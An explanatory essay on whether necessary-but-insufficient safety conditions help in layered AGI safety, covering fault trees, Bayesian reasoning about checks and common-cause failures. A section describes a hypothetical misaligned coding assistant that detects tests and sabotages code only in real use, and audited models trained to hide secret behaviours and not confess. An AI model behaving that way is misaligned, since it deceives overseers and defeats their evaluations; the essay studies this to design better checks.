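# Are necessary but insufficient safety conditions useful in layered AGI safety?

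## What is a necessary but insufficient safety condition, and how does it differ from a protective layer?

Working brakes are necessary for a car to be safe, but they aren't sufficient, because the steering may be loose, the tyres bald or the driver drunk. An inspector who finds that the brakes have failed can declare the car unsafe immediately, but if the brakes work, the inspector has ruled out only one way the car could be unsafe and must check for others.

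Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Many proposals for making it safe name conditions that any safe AGI would have to meet, such as that its operators can switch it off or that it never crosses certain forbidden lines. Few of the people who propose these conditions would claim that an off switch makes a system safe, but it might still be worth having, especially alongside other safeguards. How much it adds to them is harder to judge than it looks, partly because people use the word "safeguard" for things that combine in opposite ways.

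### Conditions, checks and layers

A condition is *necessary* for safety if the system is unsafe whenever the condition fails. It is *sufficient* if the system is safe whenever the condition holds. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) defines the terms this way and gives air as an example of a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for human life, since people also need water.

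Several necessary conditions can together be sufficient. Swartz lists seven that are jointly sufficient for being a square (four sides, all straight, all equal and so on), but such complete lists are rare outside geometry. Thomas White, who wrote a philosophy textbook, listed five conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player: the machine works, the batteries are good, the earphones are plugged in, the tape is sound and has music on it, and the listener operates the controls correctly. White said these were jointly sufficient. Swartz's students pointed out that the listener must also not be deaf, that the tape must not have reached its end, and that the listener must not die before hearing the sound. Swartz saw no practical limit to the list. Safety is more like the Walkman than the square, so a system that satisfies every known condition may still fail to meet one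 that nobody has thought of.

A *check* is a test of whether a condition holds, and it can give the wrong result even when the condition is well chosen. A garage is right to test whether a car's brakes work, but if it tests them on a flat, dry floor, it may pass brakes that fade on a long descent.

A *protective layer* is a mechanism that can stop or limit harm by itself, even if other mechanisms have failed. For example, a seat belt can reduce injury in a crash even if the brakes, the steering and the driver have all failed. *Defence in depth* is the use of several such layers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

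The best-known picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model, developed by the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes each layer as a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all. Some holes come from *active failures*, the slips and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Other holes come from *latent conditions*, weaknesses left by designers, builders and managers that can lie dormant for years. The model took about ten years and several versions to reach its familiar form, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020). *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*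 opens with a restatement in which the holes open and close at random, which emphasises chance over deliberate action. That emphasis suits hospitals better than it suits a machine that might search for holes.

### "All must hold" and "all must fail"

Suppose a safe system must satisfy five conditions, each of which holds with probability 0.95. If the conditions are independent, all five hold with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the probability that at least one fails is about 0.23.

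Suppose five protective layers stand between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and each layer fails one time in ten. Each layer is less reliable than the individual conditions were, but if the layers fail independently, the probability that all five fail together is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Adding independent layers therefore reduces the chance that they all fail, whereas adding conditions reduces the chance that they all hold.

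In reliability engineering, a set of necessary conditions is a series system, and a set of protective layers is a parallel system. A series system fails if any component fails, whereas a parallel system fails only if all of them do. The textbook chapter *Hazard Risk Assessment Calculations* gives the reliability of a series system as the product of its components' reliabilities. The calculations for both kinds of system assume that the components function independently. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* also describes an r out of n model, which covers the cases between these two. In this model, a system of n identical components works as long as at least r of them do, so five necessary conditions are a five-out-of-five system and five layers are a one-out-of-five system.

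A fault tree shows this difference in a diagram. It starts from an unwanted event, the "top event", and works backwards to the causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, describes two basic types of gate that connect events in the tree. An OR gate passes a fault upwards if any of its inputs occurs. For example, a valve may be closed because the hardware failed, someone shut it for a test, or someone made a mistake. An AND gate passes a fault upwards only if all its inputs occur, so a power line goes dead only when both fuel cells and the battery have failed. A missing necessary condition enters through an OR gate in a tree whose top event is "the system is unsafe", while the failures of protective layers enter through an AND gate in a tree whose top event is "someone gets hurt".

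With the numbers above, a system has a 23% chance of lacking something it needs, so its probability of being safe is at most 0.77. Because the five conditions are not sufficient, the true figure is lower by the probability that a system meets all five and is still unsafe. Someone who mistook the conditions for layers would instead multiply the five 0.05 failure probabilities together, get about one in three million, and call the same system almost certainly safe.

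Necessary conditions are easy to mistake for layers, partly because checks sometimes do behave like layers. If five garages each test the brakes by a different method, a car with bad brakes gets through only if all five miss the fault. But if one garage tests the brakes, another the steering and a third the tyres, a car whose only fault is bad brakes will rightly pass the steering and tyre tests, so only the brake test can catch it. Both arrangements produce a similar list of passed tests, so the list alone doesn't show which one was used.

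The assumption of independence also matters far more for layers than for conditions. Without it, the probability that all five conditions hold is between 0.75 and 0.95, so the independent figure of 0.77 is already near the pessimistic end. The probability that all five layers fail together can be anywhere from zero to one in ten, and at one in ten, five layers provide no more protection than one.

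The same component can be a protective layer against one failure and a necessary condition for avoiding another. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two valves side by side in an operation with two phases. At least one valve must open in each phase, and both must be closed at the end of each. If one valve sticks shut, the other can still open, but one valve stuck open is enough to fail the system. Each valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to open in each phase and a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to close. Over both phases, the system has about an 8 in 10,000 chance of failing, and almost all of that comes from valves failing to close.

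### Conditions of safety and conditions of harm

Harm also has necessary conditions, and these are much more useful for showing that a system is safe than the necessary conditions for safety discussed so far.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) includes G. H. von Wright's definition, by which one thing is necessary for another exactly when its absence is sufficient for the other's absence. If an off switch is necessary for safety, a system without one is unsafe, but a system with one is not necessarily safe. If some factor is necessary for a harm, the harm cannot occur without that factor. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of chemical reactions, many of which go to completion only when a catalyst is present. A chemist who knows that there is no catalyst can rule out the completion of such a reaction, although having a catalyst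 does not mean that the reaction will run.

The factor might be a capability or an opportunity. If an AI system could bring about a certain catastrophe only by designing a new pathogen, then proof that it cannot design one rules out that catastrophe, whatever the system's aims. Proof that its operators can switch it off provides no comparable guarantee. Both findings concern "a necessary condition", but the first condition is necessary for catastrophe and the second for safety, a difference that a careless summary could miss.

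The stronger inference rules out only the harm that needs the factor, so an AI that cannot design pathogens may still be dangerous in other ways. It also fails if the harm can occur without the factor. Swartz made a correction of this kind to White's list, noting that a Walkman needs a power source but not strictly good batteries, because it can run from a wall adapter. Similarly, an AI that is said to need internet access to cause some harm may have another way to cause it. Finally, failing to find the factor is not enough to establish that it is absent.

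Fault-tree analysts apply this reasoning systematically. They can convert a fault tree into its logical complement, a *success tree*, and read off its minimal path sets, which Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest calling "minimal prevention sets" to be more descriptive. These are the smallest sets of basic events whose non-occurrence guarantees that the top event will not occur. Preventing every event in one of these sets is as close as engineering comes to a sufficient condition for safety, but the guarantee is only as good as the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a tree contains only faults that contribute to one particular top event, and of those only the ones the analyst judged realistic.

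### Necessary for what?

It is odd to call a safeguard necessary and then surround it with other safeguards. If the handbrake can stop the car when the footbrake fails, a working footbrake was not strictly necessary for getting home alive. If nothing else can stop the car, the footbrake was necessary, and the car has a single point of failure, a component whose loss is enough to cause the accident. In a fault tree, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* and the NASA handbook explain, that component's failure is a set of size one. Stamatelatos and colleagues say such single failures are often weak links, where engineers concentrate upgrades. A strictly necessary safeguard therefore has no backup, so it seems that nobody could coherently want a necessary condition as one part of a layered defence.

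The logic is sound, but the idea is still defensible because people who call a safeguard necessary usually mean something weaker, and two weaker meanings make good sense.

A safeguard can be *necessary for a stated level of assurance*, where assurance means justified confidence that harmful failures will not exceed a stated rate. Suppose a regulator accepts harm on no more than one in 100,000 occasions. The five independent layers described earlier meet that target exactly. Removing any one of them raises the rate to one in 10,000, ten times the limit. Each layer is therefore necessary for the claim that the system meets the target, even though the system would have stayed safe without it on almost every occasion. The footbrake is necessary in the same sense, because a car without a working one should fail inspection even if a careful driver could get it home using only the handbrake.

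Whether a layer is necessary in this sense depends on the target failure rate and on the other layers in place. If the regulator relaxes the target to one in 10,000, any four of the five layers are enough, so no single layer is necessary. Adding a sixth independent layer has the same effect without changing the target. So when someone says that a safeguard is necessary for AGI, it is fair to ask what failure rate they have in mind and which other safeguards they are assuming.

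A safeguard can also be *necessary for other layers to work*. A monitor that detects dangerous behaviour protects nobody unless someone can act on the alarm, most obviously by using the off switch to stop the system. A human reviewer who objects to one of the system's plans needs the off switch for the same reason.

Suppose the monitor and the reviewer each miss one dangerous act in ten, and the switch fails one time in ten, all independently. An analyst who counts these as three layers multiplies the rates and gets a one in 1,000 chance of harm. But harm occurs if the switch fails or if both the monitor and the reviewer miss the act, so the probability is about 0.109, or roughly one in nine, which is more than a hundred times the analyst's figure. The switch accounts for nearly all of this risk. Improving the monitor would hardly reduce it, while a switch that failed one time in 1,000 would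 bring it down to about 0.011.

The two meanings call for different responses. If a safeguard is necessary for a level of assurance, a developer can replace it with another of equal quality, or add another layer and stop depending on it. If other layers rely on a safeguard to work, adding layers of the same kind does not help, because they will rely on it too. The developer has to make that safeguard very reliable or find a protection that does not depend on it. The ability to switch a system off may be necessary in both senses, which is probably one reason it comes up so often.

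### What one layer contributes

An ordinary protective layer, then, is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for safety, yet it still contributes to it. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) discusses the same puzzle about causation, using the example of experts who trace a house fire to an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for the fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been an efficient sprinkler in the right spot. Yet the experts are surely entitled to say that the short-circuit caused the fire.

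Mackie's answer is that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions which together were enough for the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. He called such a factor an *inus condition*, from the initials of four words: the factor is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set, and the set as a whole is *unnecessary* for the result (other sets could produce it) but *sufficient* for it. In symbols, A is an inus condition of a result P when

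(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other members of A's set (here, the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler). Y stands for all the other sets that would also produce the result, such as the one with the oil stove.

A protective layer adds one more thing that must go wrong before harm occurs, and its failure is typically an inus condition of that harm. The sprinkler in Mackie's example is such a layer, and its absence is an inus condition of the fire, just as the short-circuit is. A short-circuit and something to burn are enough for a fire in a house with no sprinkler, but if the house has one, the sprinkler must also fail.

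In fault-tree analysis, the same idea is called a *minimal cut set*, which is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, but are not enough if any one is removed. (Stamatelatos and colleagues offer "minimal failure set" as a plainer term.) A new layer adds its own failure to each cut set it covers. If that failure is independent of the others, the probability of each of those sets is multiplied by the layer's failure rate, so a layer that fails one time in ten cuts each probability to a tenth.

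A protective layer does nothing for the cut sets it does not cover, which correspond to Mackie's Y. Suppose there are two routes to harm, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a developer adds a layer to one of them that fails one time in ten. The total risk, which analysts approximate by adding the probabilities of the cut sets, falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. A second such layer on the same route brings it to 1.01 in 1,000. A tenth layer would make no measurable difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the other route. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a fault tree contribute significantly to the probability of the top event. A layer's value therefore depends heavily on which routes it covers and cannot be judged from its failure rate alone.

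Mackie's scheme also covers the extreme cases. If a safeguard's failure is a complete set without any X, the safeguard is strictly necessary for safety and the system has a single point of failure. If its failure belongs to every set, there is no Y, so harm cannot occur while the safeguard works, and the safeguard is sufficient for safety. Developers would like a safeguard of the second kind for AGI, but most of the safeguards they can build have both an X and a Y.

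Mackie himself noted that a "necessary part" of a set may be replaceable, as a watchman with a hose might replace the sprinkler. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, therefore states the theory with "non-redundant" in place of "necessary", and "non-redundant" is also the better word for safeguards. *Causal minimality in the Boolean approach to causal inference* reports Baumgartner's 2008 objection that Mackie's requirement of non-redundancy is still too weak, along with a stronger criterion that some methods for inferring causes now use. The objection matters more for researchers who must discover causes in data than for engineers describing layers they deliberately put in place.

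### Gates and built-in safeguards

Developers can use the condition "the operators can switch the system off" in a safety plan in two ways. They can use it as a *gate*, sending the system stop commands in a large number of trials before release and holding the system back if it resists. Or they can *enforce the condition by design*, for example with a power cut-off that works whatever the system does.

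A gate gives developers information about a system, which they will hopefully use when deciding whether to release it. The trials don't change the system, and they can't stop a failure that happens months later. A cut-off does change the system and is present at the moment of danger, so it can be a protective layer in the proper sense.

Gates and built-in safeguards also fail differently. A gate fails when it passes a system that lacks the condition, and even a correct result can go out of date. Brakes that were sound at inspection wear down, and the holes in Reason's model keep opening after an audit. A built-in safeguard fails when it does not work when someone needs it. Safeguards still need checks, such as a test of whether the cut-off really cuts the power, and such a test is itself a gate.

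A cut-off that works nine times in ten is a mediocre device but may be quite valuable as one layer among several, whereas a test that nine out of ten unsafe systems would pass is nearly worthless, however important the condition it checks.

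## How much does passing such a check raise confidence?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives how much passing a check for a necessary condition raises the probability that a system is safe. The increase depends on two numbers. The *prior probability*, s, is the probability that the system is safe, judged before the check. The *false-pass rate*, q, is the share of unsafe systems that pass it.

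Imagine 1,000 systems, 900 of which are safe, so that s is 0.9. If the check makes no mistakes, all 900 safe systems pass, because a system that lacked a necessary condition would not be safe. If q is 0.5, then 50 of the 100 unsafe systems pass as well. A system that passes is therefore one of 950, of which 900 are safe, and the probability that it is safe has risen from 0.9 to 0.947. In general, the probability after a pass is

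s / (s + (1 − s)q)

and the probability after a failure is zero.

With s still at 0.9, passing a check with a false-pass rate of 0.9 raises the probability that the system is safe only to 0.909, which lowers the risk that it is unsafe from 10% to 9.1%. If the false-pass rate is 0.1, the probability rises to 0.989 and the risk falls to 1.1%.

How much a pass raises confidence depends entirely on how many unsafe systems would have failed the check, not on how important the condition is. Suppose every safe AGI must have a working off switch, but nearly every unsafe AGI likely to be built would have one too. Confirming that a system has the switch would then barely raise confidence that it is safe.

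The formula's denominator, s + (1 − s)q, is the probability that the system passes, so the confidence after a pass is the prior divided by that probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, a hypothesis always gains support from evidence that it entails, but it gains less if that evidence was likely anyway. When s and q are both 0.9, the developer should be 99% sure of a pass before running the check. Political scientists who test explanations of single historical cases call such a check a "hoop test", which *Process tracing* defines as one whose failure "bodes especially badly for a claim". Passing a hoop test keeps the claim viable but may add little support for it.

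### When safe systems can fail

Real checks sometimes pass unsafe systems and fail safe ones. A test of the off switch might pass a system that would later resist being switched off, or fail a safe system because of a network fault during the trial.

If the test wrongly passes some systems that don't meet the condition, that raises q, the share of unsafe systems that pass. Suppose that 40% of unsafe systems meet the condition, and that the test wrongly passes one in six of the rest. Then q is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6, or 0.5. A flawless test would reduce q to 0.4, but the developer would have to check a different condition to get it any lower.

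Mistakes of the second kind need a third number, a, for the share of safe systems that pass. The probability after a pass becomes

sa / (sa + (1 − s)q)

If one safe system in twenty fails the check, so that a is 0.95, and s and q are still 0.9 and 0.5, the probability that a system is safe after a pass barely changes, from 0.947 to 0.945. But the probability that it is safe after a failure is now 0.47 instead of zero. Safe systems are so much more common in this example that even rare false alarms make up nearly half of all failures (out of every 1,000 systems, 45 safe ones and 50 unsafe ones fail). Checking a necessary condition therefore loses much of its appeal, because a failure no longer proves that a system is unsafe. A developer who wants to release the system also has a respectable reason to explain a failure away.

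The calculation is often easier with *odds*, the probability that the system is safe divided by the probability that it is not. A prior of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. A pass multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, a/q. If a and q are equal, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If a is smaller than q, a pass should lower confidence. That could happen with a check that rewards polished answers, if a manipulative system gives more polished answers than an honest but clumsy one.

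### Several checks, and the systems that pass them all

A developer who finds one check too weak can add more. If three checks each have a false-pass rate of 0.5, and their results are independent for unsafe systems, only one unsafe system in eight passes all three. If every safe system passes each check and the initial probability of safety is 0.9, three passes raise that probability to 0.986 and ten raise it to 0.9999. On these figures, many mediocre checks together are as good as one excellent check, which is the best argument for collecting them.

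But the calculation needs the checks to be independent *among unsafe systems*, and unsafe systems may differ in how easy they are to catch. Suppose that one fifth of them pass every check of this kind. For the average false-pass rate to stay at 0.5, the other four fifths must pass each check with probability 0.375, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. Anyone who measured the checks one at a time would see no difference from the independent case. The difference appears only when the developer combines them:

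| Checks passed | Probability safe, if independent | Probability safe, with the hidden fifth | Share of remaining unsafe systems that the last check catches, with the hidden fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.966 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.986 | 0.974 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.977 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | less than 0.1% |

With the hidden group, no number of checks raises the probability above 0.978. The early checks remove most of the unsafe systems that are easy to catch, so a growing share of the unsafe systems left are ones that the later checks cannot catch. The fourth check is no worse than the first and would have caught half of all unsafe systems if the developer had run it first, but it catches only about a tenth of those left.

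If a fraction h of unsafe systems pass every check, then passing any number of checks can multiply the odds of safety by at most 1/h. With h at one fifth, odds of 9 to 1 can rise to at most 45 to 1. A developer who assumed the checks were independent would put the remaining risk after ten passes at about 1 in 9,000, when it is actually about 1 in 46. Halving h would raise the maximum probability of safety from 0.978 to 0.989, which more checks of the same kind could not do.

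Confidence can even fall as passes accumulate if safe systems sometimes fail. Suppose a safe system has a 5% chance of failing each check, independently, while the hidden fifth of unsafe systems never fails. The probability of safety then peaks at about 0.971 after four passes. After 32 passes in a row, it is slightly below the developer's initial 0.9, because a safe system is much less likely to pass that many checks than one that never fails.

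Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked through the same effect for police identity parades. They assume that the prior probability of guilt is one half, and that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. They also assume that one parade in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Under those assumptions, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability is highest when five witnesses agree, and it is lower with ten than with three. Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had condemned.

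### Where a hidden group could come from

An AI system could belong to such a group by recognising tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or *misaligned* (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A company gives it 1,000 test tasks and releases it for 10,000 real ones only if it never deliberately writes vulnerable code in the tests.

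If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of tasks at random, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so a clean record would be very strong evidence of alignment. But if it can tell tests from real work, it can behave well in every test and sabotage the code afterwards. Its false-pass rate is then 1, and the company's odds that the assistant is misaligned are still 50:50 after 1,000 passes.

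Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that cannot tell tests from real use but chooses its rate of sabotage to suit its aims. If it gains nothing from honest work, its best plan is to sabotage about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing everything. By Bayes' rule, a clean record then raises the probability that the assistant is aligned from 50% to about 73%. That increase is useful but falls far short of the near-certainty in the first calculation, even though the tests and results are the same. In another version, the assistant behaves well unless it sees a signal that could appear only in real use, so extra tests without that signal provide no further evidence that it is aligned.

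These are toy models, as Kovařík and colleagues stress, and they don't show how many real systems would behave like this. They do show that the independence of 1,000 tests is a claim about the system as much as about the tests. (Engineered backups with no strategy at all can also share weaknesses.)

Bowel cancer screening offers a comparison with real data. The test looks for invisible traces of blood in stool, but some growths hardly bleed. *Effectiveness, benefit harm and cost effectiveness of colorectal cancer screening in Austria* mentions flat growths on the right side of the colon as a likely example, and acknowledges that its assumption of independent yearly tests may exaggerate the benefit of repeating them. In *Faecal immunochemical test accuracy in patients referred for surveillance colonoscopy*, a study of 1,041 high-risk patients, one test detected 28% of advanced adenomas, growths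 that can turn into cancer. Taking two samples did not significantly improve results for advanced adenomas and cancers combined. Yet the study's simulation projected that five rounds of screening would detect 81% of advanced adenomas, which is what five independent tests would give (1 − 0.72⁵).

A larger review, *Repeat Faecal Immunochemical Testing for Colorectal Cancer Detection* (Gerrard, Garau and colleagues, 2024), found results more favourable to repeat testing. It covered five studies in which a first test at the most sensitive common threshold had missed some cancers. In four of them, a second test detected at least half of the missed cancers, though in some of these studies the first test had missed only one or two. For cancers and advanced adenomas together, the median reduction in missed cases was only 12.7%. The second test also raised the share of people who tested positive by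 around 4.5 percentage points, so more people needed further investigation.

van der Meulen, Lansdorp-Vogelaar and colleagues (2016), in *Nonbleeding adenomas*, combined screening data with a model and concluded that repeat tests systematically miss some adenomas. By their estimate, this lowers the long-run reduction in cancer deaths among participants from 59.0% to 55.2%. The hidden group there costs something without making repeated screening pointless. It would matter far more to a developer who needed the remaining risk to be one in 10,000.

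### What the formula leaves out

The false-pass rate is the most important number in these calculations and the hardest to obtain. Measuring it directly would require a representative sample of unsafe AGIs, which nobody has. Researchers can build substitutes by training hidden faults into existing models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country's interests, and not to confess it. An automated investigator questioned each model and then had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best additional tool.

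Those results correspond to false-pass rates of 0.645 and 0.42. At those rates, a pass would raise a prior of 0.9 to 0.933 and 0.955, respectively. Both updated figures are probably too high. The investigator knew there was a fault to find, and all 56 models had a planted one, so the results don't show how often it would have flagged a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that develop diffusely.

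In their results, the rate also depends heavily on the type of unsafe system. They trained some of the models on example conversations and then penalised them for confessing. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models are uncomfortably similar to the hidden fifth in the example, although the investigator still caught some of them. A developer who took the 58.0% average as the tool's detection rate would badly overestimate how often it catches models of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble.

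An audit with an unknown detection rate may only set an upper limit on how well aligned a system is. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves this for audits that add the failures they uncover to those already known. A developer who knows what share of failures the audit catches can correct for the rest. If detection gets worse as systems grow, the audited figure could stay level while true alignment falls towards zero.

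An unbroken run of passes can also come from a fault in the testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives two examples. The program that generates test cases may never produce the inputs on which the software fails, or the program that scores the results may not recognise failures. Running more tests through the same programs cannot rule out either fault, so the assessor needs another kind of evidence.

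People also disagree about s, the probability that the system is safe before the check. If only one unsafe system in ten passes the check, a pass raises a starting probability of 0.9 to 0.989, 0.5 to 0.909, and 0.1 to 0.526. People with these different starting points can agree that the pass multiplied the odds by ten and still disagree about whether to release the system. It is therefore more useful for a developer to report the factor than the final probability, which mixes the evidence from the check with a prior opinion. The 0.9 in the worked example is only an illustration. Kovařík and colleagues use 0.5 in theirs and point out that there is no academic consensus about how AI will develop.

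Finally, the formula treats every system as either safe or unsafe, but harm comes in degrees. Sometimes this makes a check look worse than it is. The assistant that could not tell tests from real work had to limit itself to about ten acts of sabotage in 10,000 tasks to have a good chance of passing, so the tests reduced the harm even from systems they failed to catch. The formula can also make a check look better than it is. Suppose systems in the hidden fifth do ten times as much harm as other unsafe systems, perhaps because the skill that gets them past the checks also makes them dangerous. Ten passes then cut the probability that the system is unsafe by 78%, but the expected harm by only about 22%.

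### Which unsafe systems would the new check catch?

The false-pass rate that matters for a proposed check is its rate among unsafe systems *that pass all the existing checks*. This can be very different from its rate among unsafe systems in general, and two proposed checks can rank in the opposite order depending on which rate is used.

A check that is nearly worthless alone can be the best one to add to existing checks. The developer whose system has passed three checks, with the hidden fifth present, is 0.974 confident that it is safe and has two candidates for a fourth check. The first catches every unsafe system outside the hidden group and none inside it. The second catches half of the hidden group and nothing else. Used alone, the first would raise a prior of 0.9 to 0.978 and the second only to 0.909, because nine in ten unsafe systems would pass it. As a fourth check, the first raises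 the developer's confidence from 0.974 to 0.978, while the second raises it to 0.984.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a tool that gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, a program that draws a model into long, varied conversations. Its average success rate was slightly lower than that of ordinary chat, at 30.9% against 35.5%. But for models that defer to users who are wrong, it succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it had 37 successes and chat had 60. So although chat has the better average, someone who already uses it and is worried about deference would have good reason to run Petri as well.

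So before adding a check, a developer should ask which unsafe systems it would catch that the existing checks would miss. To answer, someone has to describe a particular way of being unsafe and explain why a system like that would pass every existing check but fail the new one. They don't need a value for s or a precise value for q. The developer can then try to build a small model with that fault and run the old and new checks on it. The answer may change if the developer later trains systems against the new check. If nobody can describe such a system, the new check may still catch something unforeseen, but the developer has no grounds for multiplying its false-pass rate into the total.

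## What have engineers found about safeguards meant to back each other up?

A backup matters only when the safeguard in front of it has failed, so its record at other times can be a poor guide to how reliable it is then. Similarly, a check's average false-pass rate is a poor guide for a developer whose system has already passed other checks. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason a *common-cause failure*, and they have spent decades trying to prevent such failures or at least estimate how often they happen.

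### Five levels and one flood

Nuclear power has one of the most developed versions of defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety guidance for the industry worldwide. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) divides a plant's protection into five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
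| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Additional measures, accident management |
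| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

The levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. Independence also makes a plant's safety easier to verify, because with several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can measure in practice. A few hundred trials give a fair idea of whether a device fails one time in 100, but no feasible number of trials would confirm that it fails only one time in ten million.

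Under the guidance, every level of defence is necessary for a stated degree of assurance. Operators may not keep a plant running without one element of the defence just because the others remain. Designers may not use accident management at level 4 to excuse weaknesses at earlier levels.

The 1996 guidance also warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could impair several levels at once, by causing an accident and disabling the equipment for dealing with it. Walls and distance can protect duplicate pumps from the same fire, but not from a design mistake that both pumps share. Engineers guard against mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance with *diversity*, which means doing the same job in different ways. For a few events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel, independent levels are not feasible, so engineers rely on precautions such as better materials, regular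 inspection and larger safety margins.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake brought down the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. According to the IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, the reactors shut down automatically and the plant responded as designed. The tsunami that followed came over walls too low to stop it. The flood disabled all but one of the emergency generators, along with switchboards, some of the batteries and the seawater cooling pumps.

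One flood had therefore overcome the site's defences at level 1 and disabled much of the equipment at levels 2 and 3. It also undermined level 4, because operators had to manage a severe accident with few working instruments. Level 5, the emergency response, suffered too, because it had to take place in a region that the earthquake and tsunami had just devastated. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) traces much of the failure to planners' assumptions. They had assumed that a plant would never lose all electrical power for more than a short time, had not considered a crisis at several reactors on one site, and had made too little provision for a nuclear accident during a natural disaster.

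*Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* describes the equipment as very reliable within the scope of its design, but the designers had not prepared it for a natural event this extreme. Good records for individual components did not show that the equipment would survive, because they came from conditions in which the components did not all face the same flood.

Diversity helped a little. The generator that kept working was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building, and operators used it to cool two of the six reactors. Two other air-cooled generators also escaped the water, but they shared a weakness in their connections to the plant, because the flood reached the switchboards.

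The Fukushima accident led nuclear engineers to ask for more independence between layers, while keeping the layers themselves. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary of the agency's findings, includes the recommendation that every layer be independent and protected well enough that one hazard does not challenge them all at once. IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the five levels.

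### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Placing two pumps far apart can protect them from the same flood, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes wherever they run. In *N-version programming*, an attempt to give software real backups, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. The idea dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), which adds that language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment with the idea again.

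The inspiration came from hardware, where parts that wear out at random tend to fail at different times. As *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, it does not follow that design faults in software will do the same. (Hardware is not always so obliging either. At least one aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.)

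Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption statistically. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

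They then ran the 27 programs on one million more random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted any difference as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when fewer than 130 such inputs would be expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of about 100, far above the 2.33 needed for 99% confidence.

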